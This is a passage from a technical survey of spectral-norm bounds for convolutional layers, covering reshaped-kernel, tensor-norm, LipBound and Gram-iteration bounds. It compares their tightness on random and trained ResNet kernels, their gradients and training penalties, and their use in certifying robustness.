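The 5 × 5 filter with stride 4 is the worst case. Neighbouring patches overlap by only one row or column, but ⌈5/4⌉ = 2, so the formula uses the factor √(2 × 2) = 2, as if every pixel lay in four patches. Only one in every 16 pixels does, while six lie in two patches and nine lie in one. The reshaped-kernel bound for Q is almost the same, at 80.58, and with 512 channels the tensor-norm ratio is still 1.55. The 3 × 3 filter with stride 4 also needs many added zeros, but they don't loosen the bound because its patches do not overlap and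 the factor is 1.

We can avoid this loss by computing the norms of Q's frequency matrices instead of multiplying by a fixed factor. With circular padding and n divisible by s, there are (n/s)² of these matrices, each of size c_out × s²c_in, and the largest of their norms is the layer's exact norm. For zero padding, we again enlarge the grid, this time to a multiple of s. The first layer of ResNet-18 adds three zeros on each side of a 224 × 224 image, so a grid of side 228 is enough. The largest norm among the resulting 114² = 12,996 matrices of size 64 × 12 is then an upper bound on the layer's norm.

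## How tight are the bounds for different filter shapes?

At stride 1, the tightness ratios of the reshaped-kernel and tensor-norm bounds lie between 1 and √(hw) if the filter fits inside the image. We can't conclude much about a deep network from such a wide range, because the layers' ratios multiply. A simple rule predicts the ratio to within a few per cent for kernels with random weights, but trained kernels don't follow it, so for those we have to rely on measurements.

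### Random kernels

If the entries of a p × q matrix are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, its spectral norm is close to √p + √q. For square matrices with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 rows, this sum is 20, 63.2 and 200. In 2023, Delattre and colleagues listed norms of 19.31, 62.95 and 199.77 for test matrices of these sizes, presumably with entries drawn the same way.

The rule also predicts the norm of a layer with a Gaussian k × k kernel. Each entry of the frequency matrix G(ω) is a sum of k² independent weights, each multiplied by a phase, so its average squared size is k². G(ω) therefore behaves like a random c_out × c_in matrix multiplied by k, and its norm is close to k(√c_out + √c_in). For 64 input channels, 64 output channels and a 3 × 3 kernel, this gives 3 × 16 = 48, and Singla and Feizi measured 48.77.

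The reshaped matrices contain the same weights but have different shapes. R has k·c_out rows and k·c_in columns, so its norm is close to √k(√c_out + √c_in). Multiplying by k gives a bound that is √k times the layer's norm for any number of channels, and the same is true of S. T has c_out rows and k²·c_in columns, so its norm is close to √c_out + k√c_in. When the channel counts are equal, the bounds from T and U are both (1 + k)/2 times the layer's norm.

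The table compares these predictions with ratios computed from Singla and Feizi's 2019 measurements on kernels with 64 input and 64 output channels.

| Kernel | Predicted, R and S | R | S | Predicted, T and U | T | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 1.41 | 1.38 | 1.44 | 1.50 | 1.46 | 1.50 |
| 3 × 3 | 1.73 | 1.72 | 1.70 | 2.00 | 1.95 | 2.00 |
| 5 × 5 | 2.24 | 2.17 | 2.15 | 3.00 | 2.88 | 2.89 |
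| 7 × 7 | 2.65 | 2.56 | 2.55 | 4.00 | 3.83 | 3.89 |

The best of the four matrices gives ratios of 1.70, 2.15 and 2.55 for the three larger kernels. These ratios are a little below √k, mainly because the layer's norm is the maximum over all frequencies, which is slightly above the typical value at a single frequency. For the 7 × 7 kernel, the measured norm was 116.05, compared with 112 from the rule.

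Adding channels does not tighten the bound. In 2024, Grishina and colleagues increased the input and output channels from 64 to 512, and the ratio for 3 × 3 kernels rose from 1.65 to 1.73, or about √3.

### Which of the four matrices wins

When the channel counts differ, the rule also predicts which matrix gives the smallest bound. The predicted norm of T minus that of R is

$$(\sqrt k-1)\left(\sqrt{k\,c_{\text{in}}}-\sqrt{c_{\text{out}}}\right),$$

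which is negative when k is less than c_out/c_in. T therefore wins if the layer has more than k times as many output channels as input channels. By symmetry, U wins if it has more than k times as many inputs as outputs. In all other cases R and S are better.

Singla and Feizi also tested kernels with 64 output and 16 input channels, where c_out/c_in is 4. The rule predicts that T gives the smallest bound for 2 × 2 and 3 × 3 kernels, and that R and S do for larger ones.

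| Kernel | T, predicted | T, measured | R and S, predicted | Better of R and S, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 32.0 | 31.18 | 33.9 | 32.27 |
| 3 × 3 | 60.0 | 59.67 | 62.4 | 60.74 |
| 5 × 5 | 140.0 | 136.16 | 134.2 | 130.07 |
| 7 × 7 | 252.0 | 248.50 | 222.2 | 220.20 |

The switch happens between 3 × 3 and 5 × 5, as expected from the rule. For the 3 × 3 kernel, choosing T instead of R improves the bound by less than 2%. The choice matters more for large kernels. With a 7 × 7 kernel, the bound from U would be 415.14, almost twice the best one.

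### The tensor norm and LipBound on random kernels

The tensor-norm bound is much tighter for the same shapes. Grishina and colleagues obtained the following ratios for Gaussian kernels with equal numbers of input and output channels, using zero padding and 32 × 32 images.

| Kernel | 64 channels | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 1.044 | 1.042 | 1.008 | 1.010 |
| 5 × 5 | 1.082 | 1.051 | 1.033 | 1.011 |
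| 7 × 7 | 1.131 | 1.080 | 1.058 | 1.035 |

The bound and the reference norm each come from 100 rounds of power iteration, which can give slightly low values, so the third decimal of the ratio between them means little. The ratio of bound to norm still clearly approaches 1 as the number of channels grows, while the ratio for the reshaped-kernel bound stays near √k.

Fixing unit vectors p and q in K(a, b, p, q), one for the rows of the patch and one for its columns, leaves a Gaussian c_out × c_in matrix with norm close to √c_out + √c_in. A wave corresponds to one particular kind of p and q, while the tensor norm allows any unit vectors. But p and q have only k entries each, and the norm of a Gaussian matrix has a standard deviation of at most 1, whatever the matrix size. Choosing the best p and q therefore adds only a small amount to the norm, and this amount does not grow with the number of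 channels.

The published figures fit this explanation. Dividing the tensor-norm bounds for 7 × 7 kernels by 7 gives 18.2 for 64 channels and 46.6 for 512, compared with 16 and 45.3 for √c_out + √c_in. The excess falls from 2.2 to 1.3 even though the norm almost triples. The matrix R is different because it stretches vectors with k·c_in entries. The number of available directions grows with the number of channels, so the extra stretch R allows compared with the waves never becomes negligible.

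LipBound, which adds up the largest squared stretch of each output channel, gets looser as channels are added. As shown earlier, it is at least the square root of the sum of all squared weights, which is about kc for a k×k Gaussian kernel with c input and c output channels. The layer's norm is about 2k√c, so LipBound is at least about √c/2 times the norm. That is a factor of 4 for 64 channels and 11 for 512, regardless of kernel size.

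### The worst case

Both bounds are √(hw) times the layer's norm, or k times for a k × k kernel, when the kernel has a non-zero matrix at one position of the patch and zeros everywhere else. The layer, the four reshaped matrices and the four-way array then all have the norm of that matrix. This covers the one-channel kernel with a single non-zero weight that we saw earlier, and a layer with several channels that only copies its input.

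The bounds' tightness depends on how evenly the kernel spreads its weight over the patch. We can see this in a single-channel filter that applies the same three weights vertically and horizontally.

| Three weights | Layer's norm | Both bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1 | 1.125 |
| 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 3 |

The second row is a common blur filter, and its bound is only 12.5% too high. The ratio comes near 3 only when a filter's weight is strongly concentrated on one pixel. Random kernels rarely have this concentration because their weights are of similar size at all positions, which is another reason the tensor norm works well for them.

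### A trained network

The most detailed measurements on trained kernels come from ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet. Each has 13 layers with 3 × 3 kernels, stride 1 and equal numbers of input and output channels. The table gives the range of ratios in each group. The first two columns of ratios are from Grishina and colleagues and compare the bounds with the zero-padded norm. The ratios for LipBound and for the shortcut (the norm of T without the factor √(hw)) compare those bounds with the circular norm, using figures from Delattre and colleagues and from Singla and Feizi.

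| Channels | Layers | Reshaped kernel | Tensor norm | LipBound | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4 | 1.19–1.56 | 1.01–1.43 | 2.4–3.6 | 0.41–0.52 |
| 128 | 3 | 1.27–1.56 | 1.17–1.25 | 4.0–5.0 | 0.42–0.61 |
| 256 | 3 | 1.22–1.25 | 1.03–1.10 | 3.8–5.8 | 0.40–0.48 |
| 512 | 3 | 1.12–1.25 | 1.10–1.14 | 3.4–7.7 | 0.37–0.44 |

In Singla and Feizi's table, their bound is at most 1.55 times the exact norm for every layer except the first. Three of the 3 × 3 layers slightly exceed the limit of 1.5 that they give for these layers. The first layer has a 7 × 7 kernel and a ratio of 1.81 at stride 1. The random-matrix rule predicts a ratio of 2.07 for this layer. It also correctly predicts that T gives the best bound there, since the number of output channels (64) is more than seven times the number of input channels (3).

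The rule predicts poorly for the 3 × 3 layers. It predicts a reshaped-kernel ratio of 1.73, but the average over the 13 layers is about 1.31. It also predicts that R or S always gives the smallest bound when the channel counts are equal, but T or U gave the smallest bound in 8 of the 13 layers. Finding the best bound therefore requires computing all four norms.

The tensor-norm bound, by contrast, is looser in these layers than on random kernels. Its ratio averages 1.15, compared with 1.04 for a random kernel with 64 channels, and reaches 1.43 in one layer. It is still the tighter bound in every layer, as it must be, but the reshaped-kernel bound is only 1% to about 34% larger, compared with 58% to 71% on random 3 × 3 kernels.

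A likely reason is that training makes a few patterns dominate the kernel. In the extreme case, every weight is a product a_c·b_d·p_k·q_l of four numbers, one for each index. All four reshaped matrices then have the same norm as the four-way array, so the two bounds coincide. How much they overshoot depends on how evenly p and q are spread over the patch, as with the blur filters above. A kernel partway between this extreme and a random kernel would have a tighter reshaped-kernel bound and a looser tensor-norm bound than the random kernel, which matches the measurements. Neither paper tests this explanation directly.

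In the layers with 512 channels, part of the excess comes from padding rather than from the arrangement of the weights. These layers work on images of only 7 × 7 pixels, so padding affects a large share of the outputs. The last of them has a norm of 6.80 with zero padding and 7.48 with circular padding. A bound that covers every image size and both kinds of padding therefore cannot be below 7.48, or 1.10 times the zero-padded norm. The tensor norm gives 7.52, which can be lowered by only about 0.04 without using the image size.

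The shortcut is less accurate on trained kernels than on random ones. It gives 65% of the layer's norm for a random 3 × 3 kernel with 64 channels, but between 37% and 61% in the trained network. The product of the shortcut values over all 16 of the network's 3 × 3 layers is about 500,000 times too small. These 16 include three layers that Singla and Feizi treat as if they had stride 1.

### How layer errors multiply

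A ratio of 1.3 per layer compounds to about 87 over 17 layers. Delattre and colleagues measured this effect in 2023 on several networks trained on ImageNet. They combined the bounds on each network's layers into a bound on its Lipschitz constant, then divided that by the corresponding value from 100 rounds of convolutional power iteration with zero padding. The table gives these ratios, averaged over 100 runs.

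| Network | Gram iteration | Reshaped kernel | LipBound |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 1.14 | 23.9 | 4.9 × 10⁹ |
| VGG-19 | 1.16 | 30.6 | 9.7 × 10⁹ |
| ResNet-18 | 1.47 | 87.9 | 3.0 × 10¹⁰ |
| ResNet-34 | 1.82 | 4,982 | 7.9 × 10²¹ |
| ResNet-152 | 1.92 | 83,900 | 2.9 × 10⁹⁶ |

For ResNet-34 and ResNet-152, the standard deviation of the reshaped-kernel ratio is at least about as large as the average, so these two entries give only a rough idea of the size of the error. The reference in every row also combines layer norms, so the ratios do not include the slack from multiplying norms.

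For ResNet-18, the reshaped-kernel bound for the whole network is about 60 times as large as the one from Gram iteration (87.9 / 1.47). In the same paper's list of layer norms, the ratios between the two methods multiply to 59. The three 1 × 1 layers contribute nothing because the reshaped-kernel bound is exact there, and each of the other 17 layers increases the ratio by a factor of about 1.27 on average. For a given margin, the looser bound makes the certified radius about 60 times smaller.

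LipBound is too high by a factor of 2.4 to 7.7 in the 3 × 3 layers and by 3.3 to 5.8 even in the 1 × 1 layers. It is tighter than the reshaped-kernel bound in just one layer, the first, which has only three input channels. The true norm there is 15.91, LipBound gives 22.25, and the reshaped kernel gives 28.89. Using LipBound in this layer would reduce the factor of 59 to about 45. If the program left out the sampling correction described earlier, the valid LipBound value is 25.3 and the factor falls to about 51.

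The 2023 comparison does not include the tensor norm, but figures from Grishina and colleagues allow a partial comparison. Across the 13 layers with 3 × 3 kernels and stride 1, the product of the ratios is about 29 for the reshaped-kernel bound and about 6 for the tensor norm. For 13 random layers with 64 channels, the products would be about 650 and 1.75, so the tensor norm improves on the reshaped-kernel bound far less in a trained network than tests on random kernels suggest.

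### Where the factor of 1.47 comes from

Gram iteration is nearly exact for each layer, yet its ratio for ResNet-18 is 1.47. Delattre and colleagues got the same ratio when they computed the exact circular norms with the Fourier method, so the excess comes from comparing circular norms with a reference that uses zero padding, not from Gram iteration.

The measurements by Grishina and colleagues support this. For each of the 13 stride-1 layers, we can divide the circular norm by the zero-padded norm, and the product of these ratios is about 1.42. The three layers that work on 7 × 7 images account for a factor of 1.29. In VGG-16 and VGG-19, the last convolutions work on 14 × 14 images, where padding matters less, and the ratios are only 1.14 and 1.16.

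The layer norms that Delattre and colleagues list for ResNet-18 do not fit the other results. The circular norms are almost equal to the power-iteration reference values, and the ratios between them multiply to only 1.03. For the last layer, the reference value is 7.43, while Grishina and colleagues found 6.80 with zero padding. Delattre and colleagues probably computed this list with a different image size or padding from the comparison of whole networks.

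### The methods side by side

The table covers stride 1. The random kernels are 3 × 3 with 64 input and 64 output channels, and the trained kernels are those of the 13 ResNet-18 layers discussed above. Where no comparable measurement exists, the entry is the largest possible ratio to the smallest bound that holds for every image size. The row for repeated convolution covers the zero-padding method that Delattre and colleagues published in 2024.

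| Method | Ratio, random | Ratio, trained | Depends on n? | Memory | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier transform and full decomposition | 1 | 1 | Yes | n² frequency matrices | Exact for circular padding |
| Convolutional power iteration | Just below 1 | Just below 1 | Yes | Two image-sized arrays | None, approaches the norm from below |
| Gram iteration on frequency matrices | Close to 1 | Close to 1 | Yes | n² frequency matrices | Upper bound for circular padding; zero padding needs a larger grid or a correction |
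| Gram iteration by repeated convolution | At most 1.24 after six steps | At most 1.24 for 64 channels after six steps | No | A kernel that almost doubles in height and width at each step | Upper bound for both paddings |
| Frequency matrices on a 20 × 20 grid | At most 1.11 | At most 1.11 | No | 400 frequency matrices | Upper bound for both paddings if the matrix norms are not too low |
| Tensor norm | 1.04 | 1.01–1.43 | No | The kernel and four short vectors | Upper bound for both paddings if the search finds the maximum |
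| Reshaped kernel | 1.65–1.70 | 1.12–1.56 | No | Four matrices the size of the kernel | Upper bound for both paddings if the matrix norms are not too low |
| LipBound | At least 3.9 | 2.4–7.7 | No | A few sampled values per pair of channels | Upper bound for both paddings with the sampling correction |
| Shortcut (norm of T) | 0.65 | 0.37–0.61 | No | One matrix the size of the kernel | None, usually far too low |

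## How are the bounds used as penalties during training?

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the network classifies the training images. If we add the layers' norms to the loss, training also pushes the norms down. Other methods rescale the weights after each step or build the certified radius into the loss. A penalty requires the gradient of the norm or of its bound, meaning its rate of change with respect to each weight.

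### The gradient of the exact norm

Suppose the Jacobian J changes by a small matrix E. Let u and v be the unit singular vectors for the largest singular value, so that uᵀJv = ‖J‖₂. Then

$$\|J+E\|_2\;\approx\;\|J\|_2+u^{\top}E\,v .$$

Changing an entry of J also changes the best choice of u and v, but u and v already maximise uᵀJv, so small changes to them have only a second-order effect. The derivative with respect to the entry in row r and column s is therefore u_r·v_s, and the full gradient is the outer product uvᵀ.

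Adding up the entries of uvᵀ that belong to the same weight resolves Singla and Feizi's objection about shared weights. For the running filter on five numbers, the sums are 0.879, 0.725 and −0.432.

We can check this against the outer product that Singla and Feizi print for the same filter, which has one wrong sign. The entry in the second row and second column should be 0.1146 × (−0.1954) = −0.0224, but the minus sign is missing. With the correct sign, the derivative for the first weight is

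$$0.3517-0.0224+0.3208+0.1396+0.0896=0.8793 .$$

With the printed sign it would be 0.924, and multiplying the derivatives by the weights and adding would give 2.805 instead of the norm, 2.760. The largest singular value occurs twice for this filter, so u and v can be chosen in other ways, but every choice gives the same three sums.

The frequency matrices give the same gradient without image-sized vectors. Let ω be the frequency at which ‖G(ω)‖₂ is largest, and let a and b be unit vectors with a\*G(ω)b = ‖G(ω)‖₂. Then

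$$\frac{\partial\|J\|_2}{\partial K_{c,d,k,l}}=\mathrm{Re}\!\left(\overline{a_c}\;b_d\;e^{i(\omega_1k+\omega_2l)}\right).$$

For the running filter, this is cos(72°·k − 28.4°) for k = 0, 1 and 2, which again gives 0.879, 0.725 and −0.432. Taking the real part is enough to get the gradient of the Fourier method, although Singla and Feizi considered this gradient difficult because the matrices are complex.

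### The gradients of the upper bounds

Each of the reshaped matrices R, S, T and U contains every kernel weight exactly once, so the gradient of the bound with respect to each weight comes from a single matrix entry. If R has the smallest norm, we compute the gradient as √(hw)·uvᵀ, where u and v are R's top left and right singular vectors, and move each entry back to its place in the kernel.

For the running filter, the bound's gradient is (0.707, 1.414, −0.707), a multiple of the filter itself. A penalty on the bound therefore shrinks all three weights in the same proportion, while a penalty on the exact norm changes the first weight most. The two gradients still point in similar directions, so a small descent step on the bound lowers the exact norm 92% as much as an equally long descent step on the exact norm.

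The tensor norm uses four vectors instead of two. After the last update of the higher-order power method, K(a, b, p, q) is a positive real number, and the bound's derivative with respect to K_{c,d,k,l} is √(hw) times the real part of a_c·b_d·p_k·q_l. Grishina and colleagues write the same gradient using only real numbers. For each output channel, LipBound uses the frequency at which that channel's stretch is largest.

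Gram iteration needs no singular vectors. Delattre and colleagues prove that the gradient of its bound after t iterates is

$$\frac{G\,(G^{*}G)^{2^{t-1}-1}}{\|G^{(t)}\|_F^{\,2(1-2^{-t})}} .$$

The formula is easier to read in terms of singular values. If B is the bound and G has singular values σ_i with vectors u_i and v_i, the gradient equals

$$\sum_i\left(\frac{\sigma_i}{B}\right)^{2^t-1}u_i\,v_i^{*} .$$

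Every singular direction contributes to this sum, but the one with the largest singular value dominates as t grows. For singular values 2 and 1, the weights are 0.894 and 0.447 at t = 1, and 0.997 and 0.008 at t = 3.

Delattre and colleagues consider it an advantage that this gradient is complete, whereas programs that use power iteration usually treat u and v as constants. But once power iteration has converged, treating them as constants still gives the correct gradient, because small changes to u and v have only a second-order effect. The gradient is inaccurate only if u and v are still far from the correct vectors.

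### What happens at a tie

A penalty on the largest singular value lowers it until it meets the second largest. At that point the norm generally has no unique gradient. Lowering one of the two values leaves the other unchanged, so a step along a single outer product may not reduce the norm. Luo and colleagues describe the Clarke subgradient, the standard generalisation of the gradient at such points, which allows any weighted average of the gradients at nearby points. Gram iteration handles this case more smoothly because it gives equal singular values equal weight. If both are 2, each gets weight 0.545 at t = 3.

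The reshaped-kernel bound has another kind of tie, because it is the minimum of four norms. The gradient jumps when a different matrix comes to have the smallest norm. This does little harm, since lowering either of two tied norms also lowers their minimum. But the program has to keep the singular vectors of all four matrices up to date, because otherwise an outdated estimate that is far too low can be taken as the minimum and determine the gradient.

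### Adding the norms to the loss

The penalty that Yoshida and Miyato proposed in 2017, as Luo and colleagues restate it, is

$$\text{loss}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell}\sigma_\ell^2 ,$$

where σ_ℓ is the estimated norm of layer ℓ and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient of each term is proportional to σ_ℓ, so layers with large norms get the strongest push. Singla and Feizi instead add β times the sum of the bounds themselves, which pushes on every bound equally hard.

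The network's Lipschitz bound depends on the product of the layers' norms. Keeping the sum of the norms small limits this product, because the product of N norms is at most their average raised to the power N (the AM-GM inequality). For example, if ten layers have an average norm of 1.2, the product is at most 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2.

Singla and Feizi penalise a sum instead of the more direct logarithm of the product, because the factor √(hw) would have no effect on the logarithm's gradient. Even in the sum, this factor matters less than it does in a certificate. If all kernels are 3 × 3, penalising 3‖T‖₂ with coefficient β is the same as penalising the old shortcut ‖T‖₂ with coefficient 3β. The factor changes only the balance between layers with different filter sizes. A penalty doesn't have to use a valid upper bound, as long as we compute one for the finished network.

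Delattre and colleagues penalise a layer only while its norm is above a target, which avoids shrinking layers that are already small enough. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a target of 1 for every convolution. All the norms ended at the target with Gram iteration, but with the reshaped-kernel bound they scattered around 1 and reached 1.1. A layer's norm cannot exceed its true bound, so either power iteration underestimated some bounds or training had not yet brought them down to the target. LipBound overestimates the norms, so using it as the penalty pushed some layers' norms well below 1.

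### Dividing, projecting and clipping

A penalty trades the norms against the training loss, so it doesn't guarantee any particular value. Spectral normalisation, the method of Miyato and colleagues, sets the value directly by using W/σ in place of a weight matrix W with norm σ. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the divided matrix, the gradient with respect to W is

$$\frac1\sigma\left(g-\Big\langle g,\frac{W}{\sigma}\Big\rangle\,uv^{\top}\right),$$

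where the angle brackets stand for the sum of the products of matching entries. The second term accounts for the change in σ. As a result, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number has no effect on the loss.

Dividing by the norm σ also enlarges matrices whose norm is below 1. Projection avoids this by dividing by max(1, σ/λ), which changes the weights only if σ exceeds a limit λ.

Both methods scale all the singular values by the same factor, while clipping lowers only those above the limit. For the running filter on five numbers and a limit of 2.5, projection changes the singular values 2, 2.760 and 2.320 to 1.81, 2.5 and 2.10. Clipping lowers 2.760 to 2.5 and doesn't change the other two.

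Sedghi and colleagues clip the singular values of the frequency matrices, but the clipped layer generally needs a larger filter. In the example, clipping turns [1, 2, −1] into a filter with five weights, (0.909, 1.925, −0.955, 0.103, 0.019). Keeping only the first three weights restores the filter's original size but raises the norm to 2.606, above the limit of 2.5. Repeating both steps brings the norm closer to the limit.

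Zero padding and strides cause further errors, because the Fourier method assumes that the layer wraps around the edges of its input. In *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Telgarsky and Sundaram (2024) present what they describe as the first clipping method that is correct for general convolutional layers. It works with automatic differentiation, the technique that deep-learning software uses to compute gradients. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* reports a test on 100 random filters for each type of padding, in which the errors of earlier methods grew sharply with the number of channels.

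### Building the certified radius into the loss

A small product of norms doesn't guarantee a large certified radius, because the margin may shrink too. The Lipschitz-margin training of Tsuzuku and colleagues avoids this problem by adding √2·c·L to the score of every wrong class, where c is the target radius and L is the product bound.

With the usual cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability p_t that the network gives the correct class, we can see how strongly one image pushes on L. The derivative of its loss with respect to L is

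$$\sqrt2\,c\,(1-p_t),$$

where p_t includes the added scores. Images that the network already classifies with a large margin therefore contribute very little.

For the earlier network with two classes, L = 3 and a target radius of 36/255, the method adds 0.60 to the wrong score. 1 − p_t is then 0.43 for an image with margin 0.9, but only 0.012 for one with margin 5. A fixed coefficient β applies the same pressure even when every image has a large enough margin.

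Because L is the product of the layers' norms, its derivative with respect to one layer's norm is the product of all the others. For norms of 2, 1.5 and 1, these derivatives are 1.5, 2 and 3, so a penalty on L has the largest gradient with respect to the smallest norm.

Singla and Feizi also tested a penalty on the network's curvature, the rate at which its gradient changes. Their network had one convolutional layer, a smooth activation (tanh) and a fully connected layer. The penalty is proportional to the square of the bound on the convolution's norm, because the second derivative of the scores contains the Jacobian twice. Training with the penalty increased the certified radii considerably but lowered accuracy on handwritten digits from 98.35% to 94.85% at the weakest setting and to 91.97% at the strongest.

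### How batch normalisation can undo a penalty

Penalties usually apply only to the convolutions, although most convolutional networks follow each convolution with batch normalisation. Suppose a convolution has norm 2, its outputs have standard deviation 1 in every channel, and the normalisation layer multiplies by 1. The two layers together have norm 2. If a penalty makes the kernel ten times smaller, the convolution's norm falls to 0.2 and the standard deviation of its outputs falls to 0.1. The normalisation layer divides by this standard deviation, so it now multiplies by 10. The joint norm is still 2, and the network computes the same function even though the penalty is smaller.

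Even when scaling a kernel leaves the loss unchanged, shrinking it affects training. Halving such a kernel doubles the gradient, so a step at the same learning rate changes the kernel four times as much relative to its size. A norm penalty can therefore act partly like a higher learning rate, which alone might raise or lower accuracy.

Batch normalisation doesn't always cancel the effect of the penalty. Grishina and colleagues measured the joint norm of each convolution and its normalisation layer while training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, and found that it fell in all layers even when they penalised only the convolutions. One possible reason is that normalisation restores the overall scale of each channel but not the balance between singular values. If the penalty reduces the largest singular value more than the others, part of that reduction remains after normalisation.

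Controlling the joint norm directly is safer for a certificate. Tsuzuku and colleagues did this in margin training, and the clipping method of Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues can also treat the two layers as one.

### How much accuracy the penalties add

The table shows test accuracy on unaltered images. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, already reduces the norms somewhat, so the trials that vary it appear in separate rows.

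| Network and data | Penalty on | Without penalty | With penalty | Result shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10, no weight decay | Reshaped kernel | 91.26% | 92.23% | Best of 13 coefficients |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10, weight decay | Reshaped kernel | 92.53% | 93.26% | Best of 13 coefficients |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100, weight decay | Reshaped kernel | 73.84% | 74.91% | Best of 3 coefficients |
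| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100, weight decay | Tensor norm | 73.84% | 74.99% | Best of 3 coefficients |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | Reshaped kernel | 73.37% | 73.39% | Best of 3 coefficients |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | Tensor norm | 73.37% | 73.51% | Best of 3 coefficients |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Reshaped kernel | 93.32% | 93.29% | Average of 10 runs |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Gram iteration | 93.32% | 93.48% | Average of 10 runs |
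| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | LipBound | 93.32% | 90.66% | Average of 10 runs |

Singla and Feizi report accuracy gains on ResNet-32 of 0.97 points without weight decay and 0.73 with it. Both figures compare the best of 13 coefficients with a single baseline. Averaged over all 13, the gains are 0.59 and 0.19 points. With weight decay, three coefficients gave lower accuracy than no penalty. Raising the coefficient from 0.0017 to 0.0018 lowered accuracy from 92.92% to 91.89%, a larger change than either reported gain. The coefficient itself is unlikely to have such an abrupt effect, so much of the variation is probably chance. If it were all chance, we would expect the best of 13 results to be about 0.6 points above their average, and the actual difference with weight decay is 0.54.

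In the same experiment, clipping singular values at 0.5 raised accuracy by 1.05 points without weight decay and by 0.77 points with it. Clipping at 0.1 reduced accuracy by about 0.6 points in both cases.

The CIFAR-100 results of Grishina and colleagues are more consistent, since all the penalised networks beat their baseline. In six comparisons with equal coefficients and weight decay, the tensor norm did better than the reshaped kernel in three, worse in two and equally well in one. Grishina and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the tensor norm gives systematically better results. On ImageNet, the best gain was 0.14 points, and the largest coefficient lowered accuracy by about 0.3 points with either bound. Top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose true class is among the network's five highest scores, fell slightly in every case.

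The most reliable estimate comes from Delattre and colleagues, who ran each method ten times. The reshaped-kernel penalty made no measurable difference, and the Gram penalty raised accuracy by 0.16 percentage points, or 16 more correct images out of 10,000. Given the spread between runs, this gain is unlikely to be due to chance. But they adjusted the number of Gram iterations during training to make the results more stable, and they describe no such tuning for the other bounds.

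They also report a larger gain on ImageNet, from 69.76% to 70.77% for a ResNet-18. The penalised result is an average of four runs, but they give no spread for the baseline. Adding the penalty to an already trained network for ten more epochs (passes through the training images) gave 70.50%, but they don't compare this with ten more epochs without the penalty.

Lowering the norm may not be what improves accuracy. Grishina and colleagues tried penalising the tensor-norm bound divided by the kernel's Frobenius norm. Scaling the kernel doesn't change this ratio, so the penalty favours singular values of similar size without limiting how large they are. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 74.98%, practically the same as with a penalty on the norm itself. A penalty that pushes all singular values towards 1 reached 75.99%. These figures are again the best of three coefficients.

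I found nothing in the more recent work that changes this picture.

The evidence for that statement is weak, because it comes from only two 2025 papers, and neither reports a figure comparable with those in the table. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* tests a spectral penalty on small fully connected networks, not convolutional ones. Stronger penalties steadily reduced the product of the norms, but a large coefficient also lowered training accuracy. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* compares clipping methods on a ResNet-18 and a larger network.

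### Why the reported training times disagree

Published figures for the extra time that the reshaped-kernel penalty takes range from 2% to 237%. The table gives the time per epoch.

| Trial | Power steps per update | Without penalty | With penalty | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singla and Feizi, 10,000 images of 224 × 224 | 1 | 49.6 s | 54.4 s | 4.8 s (9.7%) |
| Grishina and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 1 | 141.0 s | 143.7 s | 2.7 s (1.9%) |
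| Delattre and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 11.4 s | 38.4 s | 27.0 s (237%) |

Both CIFAR trials trained a ResNet-18 on 50,000 images, and the one that used ten power steps added ten times as much training time as the one that used a single step. The exact tenfold ratio is partly luck, because the trials used different software and probably different hardware. The percentage increases in training time differ even more, because an epoch without the penalty took 141 seconds in one trial and 11.4 seconds in the other.

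One step per update, starting from the previous vectors, is normally enough for a penalty. Grishina and colleagues also restart the vectors at random once per epoch, and found that their bound stayed accurate throughout training. An epoch took 143.6 seconds with the tensor norm, about the same as with the reshaped kernel.

Gram iteration, which cannot reuse earlier computations, raised the time per epoch from 11.4 to 31.9 seconds in the CIFAR-10 trial, but only from 746 to 782 seconds (5%) on ImageNet. Computing a norm takes the same amount of work for any batch size, so it adds a smaller percentage to the training time when processing the images already takes long.

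Memory can be a greater obstacle. Gram iteration ran out of memory in the CIFAR-100 comparison. Delattre and colleagues show that memory use depends heavily on how the program computes the gradient. For a ResNet-18 on 224 × 224 images, automatic differentiation through six iterations needed 9.8 gigabytes, while their explicit gradient formula needed 4.3.

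## How much robustness has been certified with these bounds, and what limits it?

Singla and Feizi used their reshaped-kernel bound in a certificate that depends on a network's curvature, the rate at which its gradient changes. In 2019 they used it to certify about three quarters of a set of handwritten digits at radius 0.5, for a network with one hidden layer. Later researchers increasingly built networks from layers whose norm cannot exceed 1. These networks are much larger and have been certified on far harder data sets, but mostly at radii so small that nobody could see the change to the image.

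### A certificate based on curvature

A Lipschitz certificate is computed as if the scores could change at the maximum rate the Lipschitz bound allows, all the way to the edge of the certified region. The gradient at the image is often much smaller than that bound, and if the curvature is limited, the gradient cannot grow quickly nearby.

Let D(x) be the score of the predicted class y minus the score of another class t. Let s be the length of the gradient of D at the image x, and let κ be an upper bound on the curvature everywhere. For any change δ,

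$$D(x+\delta)\;\ge\;D(x)-s\,\|\delta\|_2-\frac{\kappa}{2}\,\|\delta\|_2^2 .$$

The gap therefore stays positive for every change shorter than

$$r=\frac{\sqrt{s^2+2\kappa D(x)}-s}{\kappa}.$$

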